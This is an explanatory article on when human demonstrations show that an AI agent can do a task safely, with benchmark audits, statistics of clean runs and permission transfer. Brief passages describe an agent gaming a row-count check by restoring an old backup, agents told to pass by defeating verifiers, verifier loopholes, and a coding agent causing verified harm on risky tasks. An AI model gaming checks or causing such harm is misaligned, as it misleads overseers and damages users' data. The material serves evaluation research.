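# Human demonstrations as evidence that a task can be completed safely

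## What a human demonstration proves and what it leaves open

A human demonstration is a recorded run in which a person, or a solution that a person wrote, completes a task. Developers of AI agents (programs or robots that act on their own over many steps) use these runs as evidence about safety. If someone has done a job without breaking its rules, then the job and the rules are compatible, at least for that person under those conditions. Developers also use demonstrations to constrain an agent's behaviour. They train the agent to score higher than people do, but penalise or forbid behaviour that differs too much from what people do. In both cases, developers infer what a machine can or will do from what a human did, and that inference can fail in several ways.

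### A repair on a live server

Suppose a technician replaces a failing disk in a shop's database server while customers keep placing orders. She sends new orders to a standby machine, takes a snapshot of the data, swaps the disk, restores the snapshot, merges in the orders that arrived meanwhile and switches the customers back. The repair takes forty minutes and no order goes missing. Her employer has a recording of the whole repair and wants to train an AI agent to do the same job.

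At each moment the server is in some state (which disks work, where the orders are going, whether a snapshot exists) and the technician picks an action. The recording is a trajectory, meaning the sequence of states and actions from the first alarm to the last check. Her actions follow a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The recording doesn't show her whole policy, because the policy also covers situations that never came up that night, such as a snapshot that fails halfway. Her policy space is the set of all policies she could carry out, given her hands, her passwords, her knowledge of this server and her skill, and the agent has its own policy space.

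A constraint is a limit on states, actions or expected cost that an acceptable policy must respect. In this example, the constraint is that no confirmed order may be lost. A run is safe if it breaks no constraint, and adequate if it does the task well enough to count. A run can easily be one without the other. An agent that never touches the server is safe but doesn't repair it, while an agent that wipes and reinstalls the server repairs it but loses the orders. The technician's recording is valuable because it shows a run that is both safe and adequate.

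### Three gaps in the inference

What the recording supports is this: some policy in the human's policy space completed this task safely once. Such a run is a witness, a completed run showing that an acceptable solution exists for a stated actor under stated conditions. The employer usually wants more. Write success(π) for the probability that a run of policy π is both safe and adequate, and δ for the failure rate the employer will tolerate. The recording shows only that success(π) is above zero for some policy the technician could carry out. The stronger claims are:

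- Reliability: the technician's own policy has success(π) ≥ 1 − δ.
- Transfer: the agent's policy space contains a policy that does as well.
- Training: the policy that the training procedure actually produces does as well.

Each can fail while nothing else is wrong.

A single successful demonstration doesn't show that a method is reliable. Suppose the technician never tests the snapshot before she pulls the disk, and one in five snapshots on this machine is unreadable. An agent that has all her access and reproduces her behaviour perfectly will then lose orders in about one repair in five. If a policy fails with probability p, the chance of n clean independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, so one clean run rules out only failure rates above 95%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 consecutive clean runs under the same conditions, with no failed runs discarded.

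People do discard bad demonstrations. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) gives an example on an 8-by-8 grid, where a walker crosses from one corner to the other and each step has a 20% chance of going in a random direction. The expert policy, which is the best one for the true reward, enters an unsafe cell within 64 steps with probability 24.6%. Yet all 10,000 demonstrations reach the goal without touching an unsafe cell. Ten thousand unselected 64-step runs would have included roughly 2,460 violations, so either the demonstrations were selected or they stopped well short of 64 steps. Zhou and Li remark that human experts, too, tend to perform only successful demonstrations.

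Now suppose the technician is reliable, tests every snapshot and has 500 clean repairs behind her. But redirecting the orders requires an administrator's account, which the security team will not give to software, so no policy available to the agent can reproduce what she does. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting loss misspecification error and points out that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can reduce it. Its examples include a humanoid robot whose body cannot exactly copy human motion and a self-driving car that cannot read hand gestures at an intersection as a human driver can. (When the agent lacks information, as with the gestures, researchers call this an imitation gap.) *Hand2Robot* (2026), which describes a framework for teaching household robots, gives the simpler example of a person who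 starts a task with hands outside the robot's workspace. The agent might still have a different safe policy, perhaps copying orders to several machines faster than any human could, but the technician's run is no evidence for it.

Finally, the developers could give the agent the account and a colleague to swap the disk. Its policy space would then contain a safe policy, but training would still have to find it. Suppose the developers reward short outages and check for lost orders by counting rows in a few old tables. Restoring last night's backup takes six minutes and passes the check, so the agent learns to do that, and today's orders are lost. The developers optimised a proxy reward, a score that only approximates what they want.

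Imitating safe demonstrations can also produce an unsafe policy. Zhou and Li gave their 10,000 clean runs to an apprenticeship-learning algorithm, which infers a reward function from demonstrations and then finds a good policy for it. The resulting policy entered an unsafe cell with probability 82.6%. The expert and the learner had the same moves on the same grid, so the problem was not transfer from one to the other. The clean runs showed where the goal was but contained no failures, so the inferred reward hardly distinguished unsafe cells from their neighbours. When Zhou and Li added an automatic checker that fed violations back to the learner as counterexamples, and set the tolerated risk at 5%, the learner found a policy with a risk of 4.2%, much lower than the expert's own.

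Espinosa-Dice and colleagues divide the difference between expert and learner into three errors: misspecification, optimisation error from imperfect search, and finite sample error from too few demonstrations. The last two belong to the training gap. The division has no term for an unreliable expert because it measures only how far the learner's performance falls short of the expert's, so a learner with none of these errors can still be unsafe.

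### Witness and anchor

A demonstration serves as a witness when it shows that a task has an acceptable solution under its constraints. Developers need to know this before training or testing, because if no such solution exists, an agent's failure is not evidence about its ability. Demonstrations can also serve as an anchor during training. An anchor is any penalty or hard limit that keeps the trained policy close to the demonstrations or to a base policy, which is often a model trained to imitate people.

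The technician's run is a witness that the job is possible, but it does not give the developer an anchor. The agent may still learn by trial and error on a simulated server, with nothing pulling it towards the technician's methods. One run would be a poor anchor anyway, because it covers only the states of a single night and the agent will soon meet others.

Penalising an agent for departing from human behaviour doesn't show that a task can be done safely. An employer could record a thousand technicians at routine work, train a model to imitate them and penalise the agent for departing from that model. If none of the technicians ever replaced a disk under load without losing orders, the penalty keeps the agent close to the behaviour of people who have never done this job safely. It could also keep the agent from using the only safe method available to it, if no human works that way.

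The two uses also need different evidence. A single run can serve as a witness if someone has checked it thoroughly and it matches the exact task and the agent's own conditions. An anchor needs enough runs to cover the situations the agent will reach, and some reason to believe that behaviour close to the recorded behaviour is also acceptable. In the server case, swapping the disk one command before the snapshot finishes looks almost identical to the technician's run, but it can be disastrous.

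### Decision processes, occupancy and divergence

The usual model of a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward r for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the future depends on the past only through the present state. The value of a policy π is its expected discounted reward:

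J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Reinforcement learning is the search, by trial and error, for a policy with a high J.

A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs c, each with a limit d that an acceptable policy must respect:

C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

For the server, d could be 0 and c could be 1 whenever an order disappears. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) calls the set of policies that meet every limit the feasible policy set and assumes that it is not empty. This assumption is standard, and a safe demonstration is evidence for it in a particular case. The evidence is limited because C(π) is an average over all the runs a policy might produce, and a demonstration is only one run. With d = 0, a single lost order shows that a policy exceeds the limit, but a run with no lost orders doesn't prove that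 the policy meets it. The feasible set also depends on who is acting, so a technician's run is evidence about her feasible set, and the agent's could still be empty.

An occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each combination of state and action. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, define it as a discounted count, where the symbol 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise:

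μ(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s and aₜ = a) ]

When states and actions are finite in number, the expected cost is a weighted sum, C(π) = Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a), and the expected reward has the same form. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same expected reward and incur the same expected costs, whatever the rewards and costs are. This is useful when nobody has written the constraints down. The policy can also be recovered from the measure. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes that dividing μ(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of action a in that state. A learner can therefore imitate an expert by matching the expert's occupancy measure. But that measure has to be estimated from samples, and a single repair is a very small sample.

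KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how strongly one policy's choices would give it away as not being another policy. For two policies p and q in the same state, the formula is

D(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) )

and the unit is the nat. Say a model trained to imitate technicians (q) takes a snapshot first with probability 99% and wipes the disk with probability 1%, while the trained agent (p) does each half the time. Then D(p ‖ q) is about 1.61 nats. Swap the two policies and it is about 0.64. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, stress this asymmetry, because a learner that minimises one direction averages over several distinct ways of doing a task, while a learner that minimises the other settles on one of them. If p ever takes an action to which q gives probability zero, D(p ‖ q) is infinite. At the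 other extreme, an agent that wipes the disk 2% of the time where the imitator does so 1% of the time has doubled the risk at a divergence of only 0.004 nats. KL divergence registers how unusual a change in behaviour is and takes no account of the harm.

### From robot arms to reference solutions

Roboticists first used demonstrations to reduce programming. Osa and colleagues count ALVINN among the earliest successes. In this 1988 project at Carnegie Mellon University, a small neural network learned to steer a vehicle from camera images and drove it across North America. Atkeson and Schaal (1997) encountered the transfer problem early, when they had a human-like robot arm learn to swing a pendulum upright from demonstrations and found that mimicking the demonstrated motions was not adequate. Their robot instead learned a model of the task and a reward function, and used them to plan its own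 motion.

Other researchers brought teachers into reinforcement learning to make exploration less wasteful or dangerous. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) describes work from 2004 that interleaved a teacher's episodes with the learner's own. It also describes later systems in which the learner requested new demonstrations in unfamiliar states, and notes that none of this work explicitly defined risk.

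Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, assume that the expert comes within a small margin of the best possible result under the true reward, which the agent does not know. They consider every reward function consistent with that assumption and pick the policy whose worst result across all of them is highest. This policy can differ from the expert's. In the paper's example, the expert takes a route worth 100 under one candidate reward and 70 under another, while the method chooses a route worth 90 under both. In one experiment, the expert acted in a 10-by-10 grid with four types of terrain and the agent in a 50-by-50 grid with a fifth type added, which the agent avoided entirely. "Safe" here means robust to a badly specified reward, which is weaker than a guarantee that a stated constraint holds. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained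 Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, used demonstrations to learn the constraints themselves, and for that they wanted examples of failure as well as success.

In tests of coding agents, human solutions now serve mainly to show that a task can be completed. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, pairs each task with a reference solution (the task author's own) and a verifier, the program that decides whether a run completed the task. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, repaired part of that benchmark and set a "feasibility floor", meaning that a known-correct solution and the verifier should both run reliably within the task's limits on time and computing resources. *MAC-Bench* (2026), which tests groups of agents working together, reports that its reference solutions pass on all 48 tasks and that no untouched starting state does.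 The second check matters because if a verifier passes an untouched task, a passing reference solution doesn't show that the task can be completed.

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, call a run that passes under a stated security policy a "solvability witness", and they found one for 82 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks under their strictest policy. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the solution has been run and where. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, certified 78 tasks as solvable though no agent had honestly solved them, and 53 of those certificates rested on a single recorded run of the reference solution. *Veritas* (2026) reports that when the reference solutions for 66 Terminal-Bench tasks were run in the study's own computing environment, 22 failed the tasks' tests.

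## Checking that the demonstration is sound

A solution that worked for its author may fail on another machine, and a verifier that accepted it may also accept runs that it should reject. Before relying on a run as a witness, a developer should make five checks:

1. Reset the environment and replay the solution where the agent will work.
2. Confirm that the verifier accepts the result.
3. Submit an empty solution and confirm that the verifier rejects it.
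4. Repeat the replay and keep every result, failures included.
5. Check the safety rules separately from the task's success.

The order matters because an early failure makes the later results hard to interpret.

### Replaying the solution

For the disk repair, a replay means restoring a copy of the server to its state before the first alarm, running the technician's commands in sequence and then counting the orders. Builders of browser benchmarks replay clicks in the same way. The pipeline in *WebForge* (2026) replays every action of a task's solution in a real browser. It repairs or drops the task if a step fails, for instance because it refers to a part of the page that doesn't exist once the page has loaded.

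The replay must use the agent's own environment. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes a study that built its own evaluator for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and tested it by running the known-correct patches for 50 tasks. Twenty-three failed every time, for five reasons, none of which involved a model. Without that check, the evaluator's faults would have counted as agent failures.

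A demonstration that once worked can also stop working when its environment changes. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) lists reference patches that no longer run: one needs a package host that is unreachable, one depends on a web service that has since closed, and one lost part of its content in the dataset. Davidovich and colleagues found that a solution can also stop passing when an operator tightens permissions. In such cases the task may still be feasible, but the old run is no longer evidence that it is.

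### Reference runs and empty runs

The verifier should pass the reference solution and fail a submission that does nothing. Benchmark builders often call these checks an oracle run and a nop ("no operation") run. If both give the expected result, the verifier can distinguish one good end state from one bad one.

*Screen2Bench* (Maheshwari, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) tests more bad end states. Its system takes screen recordings of people using healthcare software, rebuilds the software as a simulated copy and writes tasks with verifiers. It then resets the copy, replays each solution and checks that the verifier passes it. The verifier must also fail an untouched copy, a half-finished run, wrong values and, where the task involves a decision, the opposite decision. An independent script later counted the tasks that met similar conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 produced 37 working tasks out of 40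 with these checks and several reviewing agents, and 6 out of 46 from the same recordings without them.

A task can pass both controls and still be badly flawed. SWE-bench tasks should pass them by design, because each task's tests must fail on the original code and succeed once the human fix is in place. Three experts also reviewed each of the 500 tasks in the subset SWE-bench Verified. Even so, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one task's tests import a function by a name that the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description left out. One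 such task describes only one of the three bugs that the original programmer fixed together. Because OpenAI chose the 138 tasks based on o3's inconsistent results, 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. But about 82 of them were flawed, so the rate for all 500 is at least 16%.

The human fix still shows that the tests can be passed. But the tests came with that fix, and someone who has only the description may be unable to guess what passing them requires.

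OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, without changing any reference solutions. In 247 of these 480 tasks, the main fault was in the grading setup or the container, and in 141 the tests required something that the instruction never stated.

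Their check on repaired instructions is stronger than another replay. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch wrote a solution from the edited instruction alone, and they accepted the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A pass shows that a competent person can solve the task from the instruction, whereas a replay shows only that the author's code still works.

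The reference solution can also be wrong, and replaying it won't reveal the error. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine benchmarks whose answers must follow from written rules. In one benchmark, a tax form requires entering zero if a certain line is zero or less, but the program that computed the reference answers did not apply this rule. For one taxpayer, it carried −$1,090 forward and arrived at a refund of $387, when she owed $703. Applying the rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. In another benchmark, the program counts a dependent father twice and omits the taxpayer herself, so the two mistakes cancel out and the exemptions still come to the correct $4,000. The scorer accepts the resulting tax figure, but an agent that learned the program's steps would get the tax wrong for other families.

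Someone should also read the solution. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) warns against reference solutions that state the answer without working it out, such as one for an encryption task that has the key written into it. A solution like this will pass every replay without showing whether anyone could do the task.

### The Terminal-Bench 3 audit

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues used these controls to examine a single snapshot of the production record of Terminal-Bench 3. It holds 639 scored tasks and 28,801 trials: 21,219 ordinary attempts by agents, 1,605 reference runs, 1,309 empty runs and 4,668 trials in which agents were told to pass by any available route. For 125 of the tasks, no agent had passed in an ordinary attempt. All 125 show the same 0% on a leaderboard. To find the reason for each zero, the team applied the following tests in order and gave each task the first label that fitted.

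| Order | Test | Label | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reference solution fails | Broken oracle | 14 |
| 2 | Infrastructure faults account for at least half of the ordinary failures | Infrastructure-limited | 8 |
| 3 | Strict evidence, independent of the score, shows that the task is passable by defeating the verifier | Exploit-only-passable | 4 |
| 4 | At least one reference run is on record, and every recorded one passed | Certified-unsolved candidate | 78 |
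| 5 | None of the above | Uncertified solvability | 21 |

Because the first match decides, a task with a broken reference solution counts as broken even if its infrastructure was failing too.

Tasks can score zero for different reasons. Agents made 33 attempts at iron-codex. The reference solution passes, infrastructure faults were not the main cause of failure, and the median failed attempt produced about 275,000 tokens of output, so this looks like a real failure to solve a solvable problem. On pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 ordinary attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantive work. Counting all 125 zeros as credible unsolved tasks would have overstated the number of such tasks by 60%.

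The evidence for some of the 78 tasks is limited. Of the 125 tasks, 85 had a passing reference run on record. Removing those with dominant infrastructure faults leaves 79, and removing the one with strict evidence of a bypass leaves 78. Only 25 of these had two or more reference runs. The 1,605 reference runs across the whole benchmark average about 2.5 per task but are unevenly distributed. The task counts also imply that none of the 21 uncertified tasks had a passing reference run on record. Some of those tasks may be good, and some may have no valid solution.

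Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also tested how stable their judgments were. Moving the infrastructure threshold changed the label of one to three tasks. A panel of automatic judges was unanimous on 48 of 53 contested trials, but its majority verdict matched the human labels on only 41. The five-way split therefore doesn't depend on the exact threshold, but some judgments about single trials are less certain.

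According to the audit, the "certified-unsolved" label does not prove that a task is intrinsically hard, that its verifier is complete, or that the agents failed at the skill the task was meant to test. An agent may have spent most of its time on setup and dependencies, for example. A passing reference run shows that the verifier accepted one solution, but not that the task behaves the same way every time or that other valid solutions would pass. A failing empty run rules out only the simplest kind of leak. The audit recommends repeated reference runs and independently written solutions. A safety witness needs a further check, because none of the five tests covers whether the reference solution did any damage while completing the task.

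### Clean runs and rare failures

A safety requirement usually concerns how often a method fails, and for that the number of runs matters. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of n clean independent runs, drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Consecutive clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
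| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For large n the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Medical researchers use it to bound the risk of complications that have not yet occurred. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events does not mean there is no risk. The number of clean runs needed grows quickly as the target failure rate falls. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone would take about three billion clean runs.

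By this measure, two clean reference runs for a Terminal-Bench task are still compatible with a solution that fails three times out of four. Three runs are a common-sense minimum. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes running each reference patch three times, with new random seeds and the tests in a different order, and discarding tasks with inconsistent results. This removed 6.8% of the candidates from one pool of coding tasks and 9.4% from another. But a solution that fails one time in ten has a 73% chance of passing all three runs, so this filter reliably removes only very unstable tasks.

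Repetition matters at least as much when an agent does the task. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), coding agents did the same task three times with the same starting code and settings. For 123 of 560 combinations of vulnerability and configuration (22%), some of the three results were secure and others were not. One safe run by an agent is therefore weak evidence that its next run will be safe.

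The formula also rests on assumptions that are easy to break. According to *R-BED* (2026), which sets out a framework for assuring AI systems, the trials must be independent and must come from the operating distribution, the mix of conditions the system will face in use. Replaying one script 300 times in an identical container with the same random seed gives 300 copies of one observation. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns against treating invoices from one supplier's template as independent trials, because whatever makes one hard to read probably affects the rest.

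Suppose the technician did her 300 clean repairs on only ten servers, and that snapshots on a given server either always work or never do. She then has ten independent observations, and the upper bound on the share of bad servers is 26%. If she did all 300 repairs at night, they are also weak evidence about a repair at noon, when customers place more orders.

### Keeping only the successes

The bound is worthless if someone has discarded the bad runs. The archive then contains only clean runs whatever the true failure rate, so their number is not evidence about that rate. Zhou and Li's 10,000 clean grid crossings may have been filtered this way.

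If the technician records 25 repairs, loses orders in five of them and deletes those five recordings, 20 clean recordings remain. If the developer treats these as the complete series, the upper bound on her failure rate is just under 14%. With all 25 repairs counted, her observed failure rate is 20% and the upper bound is about 38%. The developer therefore also needs to know the number of attempts, which can't be determined from the recordings.

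Selection can occur even if no records are deleted. A technician who fails one time in ten has about a 12% chance of completing 20 repairs without a failure. If she can restart the count after every failure, she will eventually reach 20, and the streak will look like evidence of a failure rate below 14%.

Retry rules can have the same effect. In one experiment, Dan and colleagues reran once any attempt that had timed out or been killed by an infrastructure fault, but only if it had not passed, and counted the second result instead. This was a reasonable way to keep infrastructure faults from skewing a comparison between models, and they applied it to every model. If a developer retried every failure in a series of safety demonstrations this way, a method that fails one time in five would appear to fail one time in 25. The WebForge pipeline also allows retries, declaring a task unsolvable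 only after the same action has failed three times in a row. Retries are fine for showing that a path exists, but they inflate any estimate of how reliable it is.

The Terminal-Bench 3 audit requires every recorded reference run to pass. This rule helps only if people record their failures. A developer who plans to count demonstrations should fix the number of attempts in advance and log each one before knowing its result.

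### Why a passing run may be unsafe

Terminal-Bench's *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task* advises authors to test outcomes rather than implementation details, so that different correct solutions can pass. The flaws in SWE-bench Verified show why this is good advice. But many safety rules concern how the task is done, or parts of the system not mentioned in the task description, and a verifier that checks only the requested result will miss violations of those rules.

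In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested the verifiers of AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena, which uses forms and orders in business software. Abrich edited reference solutions that had passed and independently checked what each edited run did. Some edits left out requested work or entered a wrong value, and the verifiers passed none of the runs with a confirmed error of this type. Other edits completed the task but also changed something nobody had asked for. In AppWorld, six of these runs passed, including some that sent a colleague the same payment request twice. WorkArena's form verifier passed all 36 such runs when it ran once at the end. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so these counts don't measure how often agents make such mistakes. They show that both verifiers confirm the requested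 change but don't reliably confirm that everything else stayed the same.

Side effects are hard to check for because, as *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes, nobody can list in advance all the ways a task can go wrong. The paper recommends a dedicated pass over the whole run to look for unrequested actions. *LegacyWorld* (2026) describes a complementary method for database tasks, which compares snapshots from before and after the run and accepts only the intended changes. For the disk repair, that would mean comparing every order, account and setting on both machines, whereas the employer's original check counted rows in a few old tables. A log of events is also needed, because snapshots miss harm that leaves no trace in the final state, such as sending a copy of the customer list to an outside address.

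*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of evidence and scores harm separately from completion. Each of its 212 risky coding tasks has a harmless twin that requires the same workflow. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, passed 92.0% of the twins and caused verified harm on 20.9% of the eligible risky tasks. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports separate scores for goal completion and process constraints, so a correct result reached through a forbidden operation doesn't look like a clean success.

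Human solutions also need to be checked for security flaws. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 186 software features that human programmers had first implemented with a security flaw and later fixed. The flawed versions pass the functional tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would have accepted all 186 as sound demonstrations. The audit in *CodeAssay* (2026) found five benchmark reference solutions with a security flaw that the auditor could reproduce.

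Zhao and colleagues also add a third control to the usual two. In the usual two, code without the feature must fail, and the repaired version must pass both the functional and the security tests. In the third, the flawed human version must pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, which shows that the safety check works. In the server case, the developer could restore last night's backup on purpose. The ordinary verifier should report a working server, and the safety check should report the missing orders. If the safety check passes that run, a pass on the technician's repair is very weak evidence that the repair was safe.

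Some errors come from how a rule is encoded. Xiao and Cai found a scheduling task that allows at most one hour between consecutive requests, but its evaluator allows 24, so a schedule with a two-hour gap passes. In other cases the rule is unclear. According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), a revision of an airline customer-service benchmark changed the users' instructions or reference actions in 29 of its 50 tasks but left the written policy unchanged. Two of the tasks depend on the same ambiguous clause, and the revised answers allow a workaround in one but not in the other. Until the maintainers decide what the clause means, nobody can say whether a run that uses the workaround violates the clause.

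## Checking that the agent has the permissions and the body the human had

A human demonstration is evidence that a task can be completed safely with a stated set of permissions, tools and physical abilities. Even if the solution replays perfectly, satisfies a good verifier and does no damage, it may show nothing about what an agent with a different set can do. The developer of such an agent must establish again that the task can be completed safely.

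A human's safe run shows that the agent could complete the task safely too if every action open to the human is also open to the agent and has the same effect, because the agent could then repeat the run step for step. One account's permissions often include all of another's. For example, a repair that works from an ordinary user's account will normally work from an administrator's. But employers usually give software less access than they give staff, so a staff member's success doesn't show that the agent could do the same. Two bodies rarely share the same actions and effects, because a longer arm or a weaker motor changes what every command does.

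### Replaying solutions under tighter permissions

Most coding benchmarks let agents do as they like inside a disposable container, whereas companies restrict the software they run. In August 2026 Davidovich and colleagues released Boundary-Bench, which measures what such restrictions cost. Twelve coding agents attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench at three levels of security:

- At the loosest level, the agent is the machine's administrator, can reach any website and can write to any file.
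- The middle level takes away the administrator's rights.
- The strictest level also limits the network to an approved list of sites and makes most of the file system read-only.

Every agent tried every task three times at each level, which makes 9,612 scored trials. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions. They found out when an operation failed, so part of any loss may come from missing information rather than missing permission.

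Before interpreting the agents' results, Davidovich and colleagues replayed each task's reference solution under the strictest level. It still worked on 50 tasks. It failed on another 32, but they wrote a solution for each that complied with the restrictions. The other seven tasks have no compliant solution because their instructions require something the policy forbids. Six require the agent to put files where the policy doesn't allow writing, and one requires a file from a website that isn't on the approved list.

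| Under the strictest level | Tasks | Average success, loosest level | Average success, strictest level | Cost compared with the loosest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original solution works | 50 | 73.8% | 71.8% | 1.14 times |
| Only a rewritten solution works | 32 | 70.3% | 54.5% | 2.59 times |
| No solution exists | 7 | – | 0% | – |

Without restrictions, agents did almost as well on the 32 tasks as on the 50, so the 32 were not simply harder. Under the strictest restrictions, success fell by 15.8 points on the 32 tasks and by 2.0 points on the 50, and Davidovich and colleagues could not distinguish the smaller drop from noise. The 32 tasks account for 83.5% of the additional failures on tasks that have a solution.

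So replaying the demonstrations under the agent's restrictions predicts where agents will struggle. A developer can do this before running any agent, and it takes only 89 replays and no model. But replaying only separates the 50 tasks from the other 39. Someone has to try to write compliant solutions to find out which of the 39 are merely harder and which are impossible.

Leaving out the tasks that can't be solved under the strictest level changes the agents' scores. Across all 89 tasks, Grok 4.5's success rate fell by 7.1 points under that level, the smallest loss among the twelve agents, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell by 18.3, the largest. On the 82 tasks that can be solved under those rules, they lost 2.4 and 13.5 points. About two thirds of Grok 4.5's apparent loss came from tasks that nobody could have completed.

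When a replay fails, the agent can't follow the human's route, but it can often find another. Agents still passed 54.5% of their attempts on the 32 tasks. Replays also predict results better for groups of tasks than for single tasks. Davidovich and colleagues ran one agent 100 times per condition on two of the 32 tasks. Its success rate stayed at 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. The median cost roughly tripled on both, so for these two tasks the failed replay predicted higher cost better than it predicted failure. All of this evidence comes from one benchmark.

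Agents may also fail to find a solution that exists. On a task that involves statistical sampling, agents passed 88.9% of attempts at the loosest level and none of 36 at the strictest, although Davidovich and colleagues had a compliant solution. The agents got the statistics right in 34 of those 36 attempts, but none left the software where the verifier could find it when it opened a new session.

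Verifiers can also depend on the human's permissions. Five verifiers checked for a tool only where an administrator would install it, or had a similar requirement that the task never stated. On one task, every agent failed every attempt under the strictest level. When the verifier was changed to also accept a tool in the agent's own workspace, 80.6% of the same attempts passed. A developer who changes the permissions therefore has to retest both the verifier and the solution.

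The rewritten solutions need the same scrutiny as the originals. Davidovich and colleagues had to replace one of their own, for a task on processing financial documents, because it passed without doing the text recognition.

An agent's performance also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and commands and passes the results back. At the loosest level, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 71.9% of its trials in OpenAI's Codex harness and 34.5% in xAI's Grok Build. This doesn't prove that any task was impossible in Grok Build, but anyone offering a witness for "the agent" should name both the model and the harness.

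It also matters how an agent behaves when it lacks a permission that the human had. On the 82 solvable tasks, the strictest level raised the share of runs that timed out from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share with a wrong solution from 12.8% to 15.5%. The share that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. A long, futile attempt in a test container wastes only money, but an agent on the live database server that can't redirect the orders and keeps trying could lose some of them.

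### Scoring demonstrations by what the learner's body can follow

A robot's body may not be able to repeat a demonstration, and the developer can't fix that by granting it an account. Suppose a robot arm with seven joints has learned to put a book on a shelf whose nearest part is already full. It sometimes lifts the book over the other books and sometimes swings it around them. The owner then buys a cheaper arm with three working joints, which can move only within one vertical plane. The new arm can lift the book over the others but can't swing it around them, and it may hit them if it follows that path as closely as it can.

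This is the example in Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*. "Dynamics" means the rule that gives the next state after each action. Their method scores every demonstration by how closely the learner's own dynamics can follow it, and the learner then imitates mostly the ones with high scores. It works in five steps:

1. Keep the sequence of states in each demonstration and throw away the actions, since commands for seven joints mean nothing to an arm with three.
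2. Put the learner, or a simulation of it, in the demonstration's starting state.
3. Train the learner by reinforcement learning to shadow the demonstration. At each step it loses reward in proportion to the distance between its own state and the demonstrator's state at the same moment.
4. Add up the distances that remain after training and turn the total into a score between 0 and 1.
5. Train the final policy by ordinary imitation, drawing examples from each demonstration in proportion to its score.

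Write D for the total distance of one demonstration, with sₜ for the learner's state at step t and sₜᵈ for the demonstrator's:

D = Σₜ γᵗ ‖sₜ − sₜᵈ‖

The discount factor γ, which they set to 0.9, makes early deviations count for more. Without it, one small slip near the start would push every later state off the path, and all infeasible demonstrations would look equally hopeless. With D_min as the smallest total among all the demonstrations, the usual form of the score is

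w = exp( −(D − D_min) / σ )

where σ sets how quickly the score falls. If σ is 2 and three demonstrations have totals of 0, 2 and 10, their scores are 1, 0.37 and 0.007. The learner will almost never see an example from the last one.

An earlier method by Cao and Sadigh depended on a model that output the action needed to get from one state to the next, or indicated that no such action existed. That model is hard to learn accurately. A yes-or-no test of whether an action exists would also discard demonstrations that the agent can't quite reproduce but that are still useful.

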